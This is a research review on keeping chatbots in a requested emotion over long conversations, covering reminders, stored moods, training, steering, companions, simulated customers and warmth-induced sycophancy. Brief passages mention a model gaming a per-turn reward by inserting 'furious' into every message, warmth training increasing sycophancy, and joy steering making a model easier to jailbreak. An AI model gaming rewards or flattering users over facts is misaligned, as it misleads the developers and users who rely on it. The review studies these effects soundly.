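The long tests are indirect evidence because they mostly measured things like a student's ADHD symptoms or a customer's changing mood, rather than a fixed requested emotion.

### Examples and reminders

The easiest way to help a model hold an emotion is to give it a few example sentences in that emotion. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, such examples mostly brought replies closer to the requested mood. But as the conversation grows, examples in the system prompt get farther from the latest reply, just as the instruction does. A reminder repeats the request close to the next reply.

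*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested when to send reminders and what to put in them. In 1,200 28-turn conversations, a model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 54. If the model had stayed in character, the total would have remained roughly the same throughout.

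The researchers inserted a message visible only to the student model, and only for its next reply. It contained either the whole persona, a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona, or a few sentences of targeted instructions. To write the targeted instructions, another model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and looked for behaviours that had become too weak or too strong.

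On the fixed schedule, the message came after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it could come after any rating from turn 8 to turn 24, but only if the total had moved at least 4.3 points from its first value.

| Message | Schedule | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
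| Short reminder | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instructions | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage. It can react only after the character has drifted. It also used more messages, typically four repetitions of the persona or five short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

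Even with targeted instructions, the students lost 7.7 points. The published rates of drift cover only the period after turn 8, when the messages could start to help. These rates imply that the students had already lost about 6 of the 7.7 points by turn 8. The students who received no messages had lost about 8 of their eventual 20 points by the same turn. Sending the first message at turn 8 is therefore probably too late.

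The effect of each message was also brief. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points in the four-turn segments that included a message repeating the persona, and fell by 5.2 points in the others. Part of the apparent recovery was probably a rebound from an unusually low score. Raising the number of messages from three to five hardly reduced the total decline, though one would expect it to help a lot.

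For the moderate persona, repeating the whole persona had a statistically significant effect, but the short reminders did not. If emotions work the same way, "remember your instructions" may be enough to keep a character furious but too vague to keep one mildly irritated.

In the kitchen conversation, a targeted instruction might be, "You just praised the curtains. You are still angry about the oak, so let that show." Writing it requires a checker during the conversation, and the checker's errors lead to wrong instructions. If the checker mistakes cold anger for neutral talk, it will tell the chatbot to get angrier when the chatbot was already doing what the developer wanted. The study has a similar weakness. Its target was the first rating rather than the persona, so a student who started out wrong would have been corrected back to the same mistake.

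### A mood stored outside the model

A model that has to work out its character's mood from the text can get it wrong. Software can instead store the mood as numbers and describe it in each prompt. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, did this for 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character had a value from −1 to 1 for pleasure (another name for valence), arousal and dominance, and all three started at zero. The mood then changed in a loop:

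1. After each round of conversation, a language model estimated how much each speaker's three values should change, and the software added the changes.
2. The software found the three closest matches among about 265,000 speech clips that people had rated on the same scales, and took their emotion labels.
3. A language model combined these labels with the character's personality and recent memories to write a short description of the mood.
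4. The description went into the prompt for what the character said next.

The software also moved every value towards zero as time passed:

new value = old value × 2^(−minutes / 120)

A pleasure value of −0.60 would become −0.48 after 40 minutes and −0.30 after two hours. A character also occasionally reviewed its memories, which could change its mood again.

In a published example, a shopkeeper named Tom tells a pharmacist named John that a man he dislikes may run for mayor. Over four rounds, Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, and the software labels his mood as happiness because John shares his suspicions. But Tom's words accuse the man of stirring up trouble for personal gain. A reader would probably see contempt or anger in them, so a stored mood can't replace checking the text.

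Three judge models scored the characters from 0 to 10 on emotional continuity, or how coherent their emotions stayed over time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, GPT-5.2's score rose from 2.1 without the stored mood to 6.7 with it. The other two judges also gave it much higher scores with the stored mood. Grok improved less, and one judge scored it slightly lower with the stored mood than without it.

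GPT-4o-mini's continuity improved too, but all three judges found its characters less believable. Claude's rating of their believability fell from 4.8 to 3.5. Fu and colleagues suspect that smaller models overact when given an explicit description of a mood.

Kimi K2's continuity score fell by 1.9 points when the researchers gave it the raw numbers instead of the description. This fits Choudhury and colleagues' finding that numbers are a poor way to request an emotion.

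The characters' moods were free to change, so continuity here isn't adherence to a fixed request. A character would gradually lose its anger under the published formula, because every value decays towards zero. A developer who wants lasting anger could make the values return to a target instead:

new value = target + (old value − target) × 2^(−minutes / 120)

If the target for pleasure is −0.51 and a cheerful user has raised the value to 0.10, a half-life of two hours means it would fall to about −0.21 in that time. A ten-minute chat would need a much shorter half-life.

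*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version for simulated users, whom a chatbot has to calm down, comfort or win over. Each user has an anger score and a trust score from 0 to 100. Before each reply, the model playing the user adjusts the scores based on the chatbot's last message. A token gesture moves a score by 1 or 2 points, a concrete response to the user's concern by 3 to 5, and a message that really changes the user's attitude by 6 to 8. Only extreme events can move a score further, up to 10 points.

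The scores then set the tone. The user should be sharp and curt when anger is above 60, and can be cold and doesn't have to be polite to the chatbot when trust is below 20. The invented example below starts with anger at 72 and trust at 18.

| The chatbot's message | Change in anger | Change in trust | New anger | New trust | The user's next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic apology | −1 | +1 | 71 | 19 | Sharp and cold |
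| The refund policy again | +4 | −3 | 75 | 16 | Sharp and cold |
| An offer of credit for the lost time | −7 | +6 | 68 | 22 | Sharp, but less cold |

This user is still angry even after a good offer, unlike Alex in *Don't Get Too Excited*, who cheered up within a few turns. The limit on each change makes such a sudden reversal less likely in the scores, but the model can still write a polite message with anger at 70. Zhu and colleagues showed that their main simulator ranked chatbots much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.82), but this doesn't show whether the simulated users sounded as angry as their scores.

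In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) use software to keep simulated customers cynical in every turn after they first express anger. The customers can become impatient when an agent reports a failure, or when it hasn't finished the task despite having all the information it needs. Each such event raises the chance of an angry outburst.

This rule prevents the customer from drifting back to politeness just because the conversation is long. It also prevents a good agent from winning the customer back, which makes it a poor model of people who calm down once someone solves their problem. Nine people compared Shim and colleagues' impatient customers with customers whose behaviour came from a prompt alone, and the impatient customers won 83% of the time. The comparison covered the whole simulation, so it doesn't show how much the permanent cynicism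 contributed.

### Training the model

Training changes the model's weights, so the emotion no longer depends entirely on an instruction that gets further away as the conversation grows. Feng and colleagues improved a small Llama model's choice of emotions by training it on *Friends*, and Soligo and colleagues almost eliminated Gemma's expressions of despair by training it on pairs of calm and frustrated answers. Training is less convenient when a character needs several emotions, because the developer may have to train and store a set of weights for each one.

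For long conversations, it probably helps to reward individual turns as well as the final result. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites an experiment that rewarded models for staying consistent with their personas over several turns and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Zhu and colleagues tested the value of rewarding individual turns when they trained Qwen3-8B to manage a user's emotions. For each turn, they calculated

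improvement = (fall in anger + rise in trust) / 200

credit = result of the whole conversation + 15 × (improvement − average improvement per turn)

The overall result is compared with other attempts at the same conversation. A message that lowers anger by 8 and raises trust by 6 has an improvement of 0.07. If the average improvement in that conversation is 0.02, the message gets 0.75 extra credit. A weaker message in the same conversation gets less than the overall result, so the model can learn which of its replies helped.

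Before training, the model scored −22.4 on a scale from −100 (a clear failure) to 100 (a realistic good outcome). Training on the final result alone raised the score to −4.9, and adding credit for individual turns raised it to 22.4.

That model learned to change a user's emotion, not to hold one of its own. A developer could use the same approach to reward a chatbot for each turn that expresses the requested emotion. But the chatbot might learn only to trigger the reward, for example by putting "furious" in every message. People would therefore need to check the results, preferably alongside a classifier that wasn't used in training.

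### Adding a direction while the model writes

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations as it writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. Wang and colleagues computed their directions much as Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion vectors, by subtracting an average over all the emotions. Wang's group had Llama 3.2 3B respond to each event with six different emotions, so the subtraction also removed most of what came from the event.

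Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If they average (3, 1) for angry replies and (1, 1) for replies across all six emotions, the difference is (2, 0). Scaling that difference to a length of 1 gives the direction for anger, (1, 0).

The researchers then removed the emotion from the prompt and changed the activations at the last token of the user's message:

new activation = old activation + strength × typical size of the old activation × direction

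The intervention changed activations in ten of the model's layers, at a strength of 8. The rest of the reply can draw on these changed activations, so the emotion can spread into it.

They also developed a more selective method called circuit control. They looked for the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each emotion. Switching off just two to four of the top neurons in each layer sharply weakened the model's internal signal for the emotion, while switching off random neurons had little effect. For each emotion, they selected about 560 components across the model and changed only those.

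The table shows how often the replies expressed the requested emotion, with 480 replies per emotion and method.

| Emotion | Prompting | Steering | Circuit control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| Sadness | 99.8% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Happiness | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Fear | 99.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Surprise | 97.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Disgust | 99.4% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
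| All six | 99.0% | 91.2% | 99.7% |

This comparison is fair because all three methods used the same model, events, judge and two-sentence limit. But the test is very easy, since the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told which emotion to look for and only had to decide whether the style matched. Circuit control and prompting both failed so rarely that it is hard to tell from this test which is better. For anger, the plain prompt did best.

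Steering was much less reliable on Qwen2.5-7B. It worked more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model harder to steer toward unpleasant emotions. But the same model expressed each of the six emotions 84% to 96% of the time when prompted to, so the steering may have used the wrong layers or strength for Qwen.

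### Prompting, training and steering on the same model

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) ran a harder and broader comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to eight emotions. The model described its current feelings, invented a personal memory or completed an ambiguous situation. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each text and scored its fluency from 1 to 5. In a separate test, the model chose its current emotion from a list, which is close to a self-label.

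The training rows below compare imitation of emotional texts with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The numbers after "steering" are strengths, and those for steering two layers aren't comparable with those for steering all layers.

| Method | Text expresses the target emotion | Model chooses the target emotion from the list | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
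| Instruction with examples | 84.6% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Instruction with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Training by imitation | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Training by preference optimisation | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |
| Steering two middle layers, 3.0 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
| Steering two middle layers, 5.0 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Steering all layers, 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Steering all layers, 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |

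Putting examples in the prompt worked best among the methods that kept the text readable. Strong steering of all layers scored higher for emotion, but its text scored only 2.4 out of 5 for fluency and 1.7 for coherence, which would make it useless in most products. People who rated some of the texts ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did. The other three models in the study showed similar trends.

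Steering does offer finer control over intensity than prompting. Raising the steering strength steadily increased the emotion, whereas adding words such as "slightly" or "intensely" to the prompt barely changed how often the text expressed it. Steering could therefore help with a character whose irritation should slowly turn into fury, provided the strength stays low enough to keep the text coherent.

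The third column shows that self-labels can be unreliable. With weak steering of all layers, the model wrote in the target emotion 73% of the time but chose that emotion from the list less than 2% of the time. With prompting, the model's self-labels scored perfectly, but it may only have been repeating the emotion named in the instructions.

Preference optimisation did worst here, although it worked very well for Soligo and colleagues, who had failed with imitation. One difference is that Soligo and colleagues were removing an emotion, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues were adding one. In the table, imitation used everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while preference optimisation used emotional posts by real users, so the two rows differ in both method and data.

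The comparison between prompting and steering is fairer because both used the same model, tasks and judge. The researchers chose the steering settings from many trials, which should favour steering, yet at an acceptable level of fluency it only matched a plain instruction. Wang and colleagues also found ordinary steering less reliable than prompting. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because only GPT-4o had to identify the emotion without knowing the target.

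An emotion can also change a model's other behaviour. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered their model towards joy, it refused fewer harmful requests and was easier to trick into unsafe answers. Prompting for joy also weakened its safeguards. Anger made its language more toxic but improved its protection of private information. Both emotions made it less likely to correct a false statement in a question. A method that holds the emotion for longer will probably prolong these side effects.

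### Would steering last through a conversation?

In principle, steering should help when instructions fade over a conversation, because the software can add the direction at the same strength for every reply. The single-reply tests can't show whether this is enough. A cheerful user and a history of polite messages may still counteract the steering, and a strength that produces anger after one message might fail after twenty.

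The anger could also grow too strong. Angry replies already make more anger likely, so if the software keeps adding the same amount, the messages could eventually stop making sense. The model would then continue from its own incoherent text. A developer might need to have the software reduce the amount it adds as the conversation goes on.

Constant steering also stays the same whatever the user says. A character can be angry about the oak and still give a straight answer about when the paint will dry, but steering towards anger applies to both subjects. A study could test this by giving the same scripted user messages to a steered model, a model with regular reminders and a model with a single instruction. People would then label each turn for which emotion it expresses, how strongly, and whether the reply makes sense.

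## What do the results mean for deployed agents?

The most important property depends on the chatbot's job. A service agent that stays cheerful while a customer describes a lost payment is doing its job badly, even if the developer asked for cheerfulness.

| Use | What matters most | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Adherence to a request that changes with the customer | A cheerful reply to a complaint |
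| Companions | Stability, including from one model version to the next | A companion that turns cold after an update |
| Avatars, voices and robots | Label-text agreement | A scowl with a compliment |
| Simulated users | Adherence and stability over a whole task | An angry customer who starts apologising |

### Customer service

The right tone for a service agent changes with the customer's mood, so the developer's software may request a different emotion for each reply. For such an agent, a high stability score would often be a bad sign.

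Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an agent of this kind on GPT-3.5 in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*. VADER, the word-counting tool, scored each customer message, and the software then chose one of three prompts that told the model what the customer felt and which tone to take. A second agent had instructions to stay stoic and focus on the problem. Thirty people each received an imaginary computer fault, such as Word crashing on opening, and a mood to go with it, such as having had a rough day at work. Fourteen talked to the emotion-sensitive agent and sixteen to the stoic one.

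People rated their trust in the emotion-sensitive agent at 4.1 and in the stoic one at 3.1 on a five-point scale. They also rated the emotion-sensitive agent as more knowledgeable (4.4 against 3.4), although both agents ran on the same model. About two thirds of participants said the agent had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the groups, and negative feelings fell by similar amounts in both. The emotion-sensitive tone seems to have made the agent look more competent without making it more competent, so Brun and colleagues worry that customers will trust such agents too much.

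The study was a class project with friends and relatives who knew the research well, so the trust ratings may be generous. It was also too small to detect anything but a very large difference in the number of problems solved. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that emotion backfired when customers knew it came from an AI.

By the study's own check, the emotion-sensitive agent matched the tone of the customer's message in 82 of 91 replies, and the stoic one stayed near neutral in 63 of 68. But the study used VADER both to choose the prompts and to grade the replies, so VADER's mistakes could count as successes.

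### Companions

Stability matters most for a companion chatbot, because people return to it for months and expect the same character. The experiments on drift compare turns within a conversation, so they don't cover what may be the biggest change for a companion, when the company replaces the model overnight.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts about two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering. The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone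 else". Of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

The ChatGPT figures are more relevant to requested emotion because Replika's update removed a feature as well as changing how the companion behaved. Neither set of figures shows how many users grieved. Reddit attracts the heaviest users, and an unpopular update attracts complaints, so some of the increase may come from a change in who was posting. The researchers measured language and made no clinical assessments.

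Some users try to get the old character back by writing instructions for the new model, which amounts to requesting an emotion themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, reports this and attempts to move a companion to another service. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but these communicate differently and some users still mourn GPT-4o. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had designed an ending for these relationships.

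A stability score within one conversation would miss a change in emotion between versions of an agent. If the old version is always affectionate and the new one is always neutral, both score 100%. An operator can catch the difference before release by giving both versions the same stored conversations and having people label the emotion in the next reply without knowing which version wrote it.

### Avatars, voices and robots

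A user of a text chatbot may never see the emotion tag, but when the tag controls an animated face or a synthetic voice, a wrong tag can change the meaning of a sentence. If the compliment about the curtains is tagged "anger", the user hears kind words in an angry voice, which people normally take as sarcasm.

An agent's face has to move when the speech starts, so the software needs the emotion tag before the reply. Waiting for the finished text would let the software check the tag against it, but would add a pause. One tag also has to cover the whole turn. "I'm so sorry about the delay. Good news, though, your refund has arrived" needs two expressions, and either one looks wrong if it lasts throughout. Tagging each sentence would help, but it would also create more chances for a wrong tag.

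If a short pause is acceptable, the software can compare the tag with a separate checker's label and show a neutral face when they disagree. If 10% of tags are wrong and the checker has the 80% accuracy of the classifier in the earlier adherence example, the checker agrees with a correct tag in 72% of turns and with a wrong tag in 0.4%. Contradictory faces fall from one turn in ten to one in 250, but the software falls back to a neutral face in about 28% of turns. This assumes that the tag and the checker make unrelated mistakes. If both confuse disgust with anger, the software will show more wrong faces.

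A developer also has to decide which errors are tolerable. A neutral face during a joke is dull, but a smile while the user describes a death in the family is much worse. An overall agreement rate counts the two errors equally.

### Testing agents with simulated customers

A simulated customer has to keep up a mood long enough to test the agent. Simulators tend to be more polite than people, and this can make agents look better than they are. Suppose agent A solves 80% of tasks when the customer stays to the end, but asks a needless question in 40% of conversations, and half of real customers leave when that happens. Its success rate with real customers is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 64%. Agent B solves 75% and never asks a needless question. If the simulated customers never left, A would score 80% and B 75%, and the company would deploy the worse agent.

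*τ-Emotion-Bench* tries to test agents with less patient customers. Its 580 tasks cover ten areas, including airlines, banking and telehealth, and require an agent to use software tools and follow a company's rules. Each customer has one of 22 emotions: five kinds of anger, four of fear, four of disgust, five of sadness and four of enjoyment. Customers also vary in warmth (warm, neutral or cold), urgency (low, moderate or high) and trust (trusting, cautious or sceptical). The 22 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 594 possible combinations outnumber the tasks, so the benchmark can't compare them one by one.

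For each task, a language model describes how the customer would probably feel. A classifier matches this description to one of the 594 combinations, and the simulator receives a matching written instruction, for example to be anxious, brief and hard to convince. The customer can still react to what the agent does. If the customer loses patience and ends the conversation, the agent fails, even if it would eventually have solved the problem.

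Singh and colleagues ran every task three times. When Qwen3-235B played the customers, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 55.9% of runs but completed only 32.2% of the tasks all three times. When GLM-5.2 played the customers, DeepSeek's success rate rose by more than 20 points to 77.5%, but GLM-5.3 came first with 78.6% and completed 66.5% of the tasks all three times. We can't tell from these scores whether Qwen's customers were more realistic or just more difficult.

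The paper concludes that emotional customers substantially reduce agents' success. That may well be true, but the main results don't establish it, because the published comparisons are between agents that all faced emotional customers. Every task also has a version without the emotion instruction, and comparing success on the two versions would measure the effect. "Emotional" also doesn't always mean upset. Excited and peaceful customers made up 59% of the larger set of training conversations, which came from the same pipeline.

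The errors suggest that the agents mostly had trouble carrying out the tasks. A judge model attributed 25% to 36% of faults in each area to missing, extra or badly ordered actions, and less than 1.7% to neglect of the customer's feelings. Empathetic replies were associated with more follow-up questions in every group of agents. They were also associated with lower success when the customer was happy and, for most groups, when the customer was afraid, but with some small gains when the customer was sad. These are correlations, and agents may show more empathy when a task is already going badly. Still, the results give operators little reason to assume that more empathy will solve more problems.

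Singh and colleagues also checked whether the emotion instructions had made the simulated customers unreliable. They examined 6,961 failed runs, flagged 449 customer turns that might contain invented information, and had a language model compare each with the customer's instructions. This check confirmed 124 errors, which the paper reports as 1.1% of failed runs. But 124 is 1.8% of 6,961, so some runs may have contained several errors, or the paper may have used a different total. Either figure is too low for simulator errors to explain most failures.

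But this test checked only facts, so a customer who had instructions to be furious and calmly gave the right order number would pass. In one published transcript, a customer who fears that a payment will fail ends by thanking the agent for "calming my nerves". That could be a natural reaction to good service or the usual drift towards pleasantness, and the test doesn't show which. Before trusting a benchmark of this kind, a tester should have people label the emotion in the customers' turns, especially the late ones and those that follow an agent's mistake.

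### When a steady mood is wrong

Perfect consistency is a poor goal for most agents that talk to the public. Suppose a developer asks a companion chatbot to be cheerful, and the user describes a panic attack in two of ten turns. A chatbot that stays cheerful throughout scores ten out of ten for adherence and full marks for stability. If the developer had asked it to be "cheerful, unless the user is distressed", the same replies would score eight out of ten for adherence, and both failures would be in the turns where they could do the most harm.

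How much emotion people want from a chatbot depends on the situation. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 participants compared unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional chatbot replies in twelve everyday situations. They often valued deep empathy but preferred moderation in some situations. The study found no robust difference between men and women. In interviews, participants liked the support but worried about authenticity and about becoming dependent on it. They judged prepared replies, so their preferences might change over weeks of real use.

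When a request is conditional, the correct emotion depends on the user, so someone has to label the user's turns as well as the chatbot's, and an error in either label can make it look as if the chatbot didn't follow the request. This takes more work than counting angry replies, but it measures what the developer wanted. A fixed emotion makes more sense for a simulated patient or a game character, but the developer still needs an exception for a user in real distress.

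### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,617 real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with checkable answers.

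The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for the smallest model's, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not have noticed the increase in errors.

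Training can damage a model regardless of tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models performed about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than training for it, but still lowered one model's performance by up to 14 points when the user held a wrong belief.

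Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on about 15,900 conversations from the same source, and the models often got worse even when the replies kept their original tone. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with or without added warmth. The researchers blame the mismatch between casual chat and factual questions, and they got better results from a smaller set of examples chosen to suit the tests.

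This shows that the damage can occur without a change in tone. Tone may still do harm, though, as some of the paper's own results suggest. A prompt for constant warmth, with no training, lowered GPT-4o mini's score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. The table below, from the smaller collection, shows scores on a test of whether models stick to what they believe when a prompt pressures them to say something else. The best possible score is 1.

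| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Both trained versions learned from the same user messages, so the difference between the last two columns comes from how GPT-4o wrote the answers. The constantly warm version did worse every time. In the version with a suitable tone, answers were direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. But training on these answers lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 0.43 to 0.32.

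Developers can therefore adjust tone and accuracy separately to some extent, but not completely. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried this by steering, mostly on Llama 2 7B, an old model. Without steering, the model chose the flattering answer 85% of the time and the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against flattery alone cut these to 46% and 26.5%, so the model also lost most of its warmth. Separating the two directions before steering gave 51.5% flattery and 43% warmth, which recovered some of the lost warmth but still left the model colder than it was without steering.

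Newer models have a similar difficulty with prompts. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with an instruction to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven of them also failed more often to give users validation they deserved. A differently worded prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of the four models that received it.

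Warmth isn't one of the six emotions, and none of these experiments asked for anger or sadness, but a developer who requests joy is probably asking for something close to warmth. A warm tone raised errors most for sad users, so developers should test companions and support agents on factual questions from simulated sad users, with and without the requested emotion, before deploying them.

### The EU's definition of emotion recognition

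The European Union's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems that identify or infer the emotions or intentions of natural persons from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, comes from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A chatbot isn't a natural person and its text isn't biometric data, so an emotion tag on its own reply falls outside the definition on both counts.

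Software such as the customer service agent that used VADER infers emotion from the words a user types. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited uses treat written text as outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, although they count the way someone types as biometric. The same agent would fall under the definition if it worked by telephone and inferred anger from the caller's voice, as would a robot that infers emotion from the user's face. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, operators generally have to tell people that they are exposed to one.

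The source of a tag matters more than its wording. If a robot detects sadness in a user's voice and tags its own reply "sadness" to match, that tag is still about the robot, but detecting the user's sadness is emotion recognition.

### Before an operator relies on the labels

An operator should first measure how often the chatbot misses the requested emotion in the operator's own service, with its users' moods and conversation lengths, because that rate strongly affects how useful a tag is as a warning. Suppose an audit against human labels finds that the tags flag 70% of the misses and wrongly flag 4% of the other turns. If the chatbot misses the emotion in 5% of turns, then 1,000 turns contain 50 misses. The tags flag 35 of them and also flag 38 turns that were fine, so more than half the warnings are wrong. If the chatbot misses the emotion in 15% of turns, the same tags give 105 correct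 warnings and 34 wrong ones per 1,000 turns.

The audit should count turns with a distressed user separately, even if they are rare, as well as reporting results for each emotion and turn number. It should also separately count the worst contradictions, such as a happy face shown with bad news, which may justify a neutral default even when overall agreement is high.

All these figures come from one model version with one prompt. When the provider updates the model, the operator should rerun the same conversations before the new version reaches users. Until it has the results, the operator should not let the tags control a face or trigger a correction.
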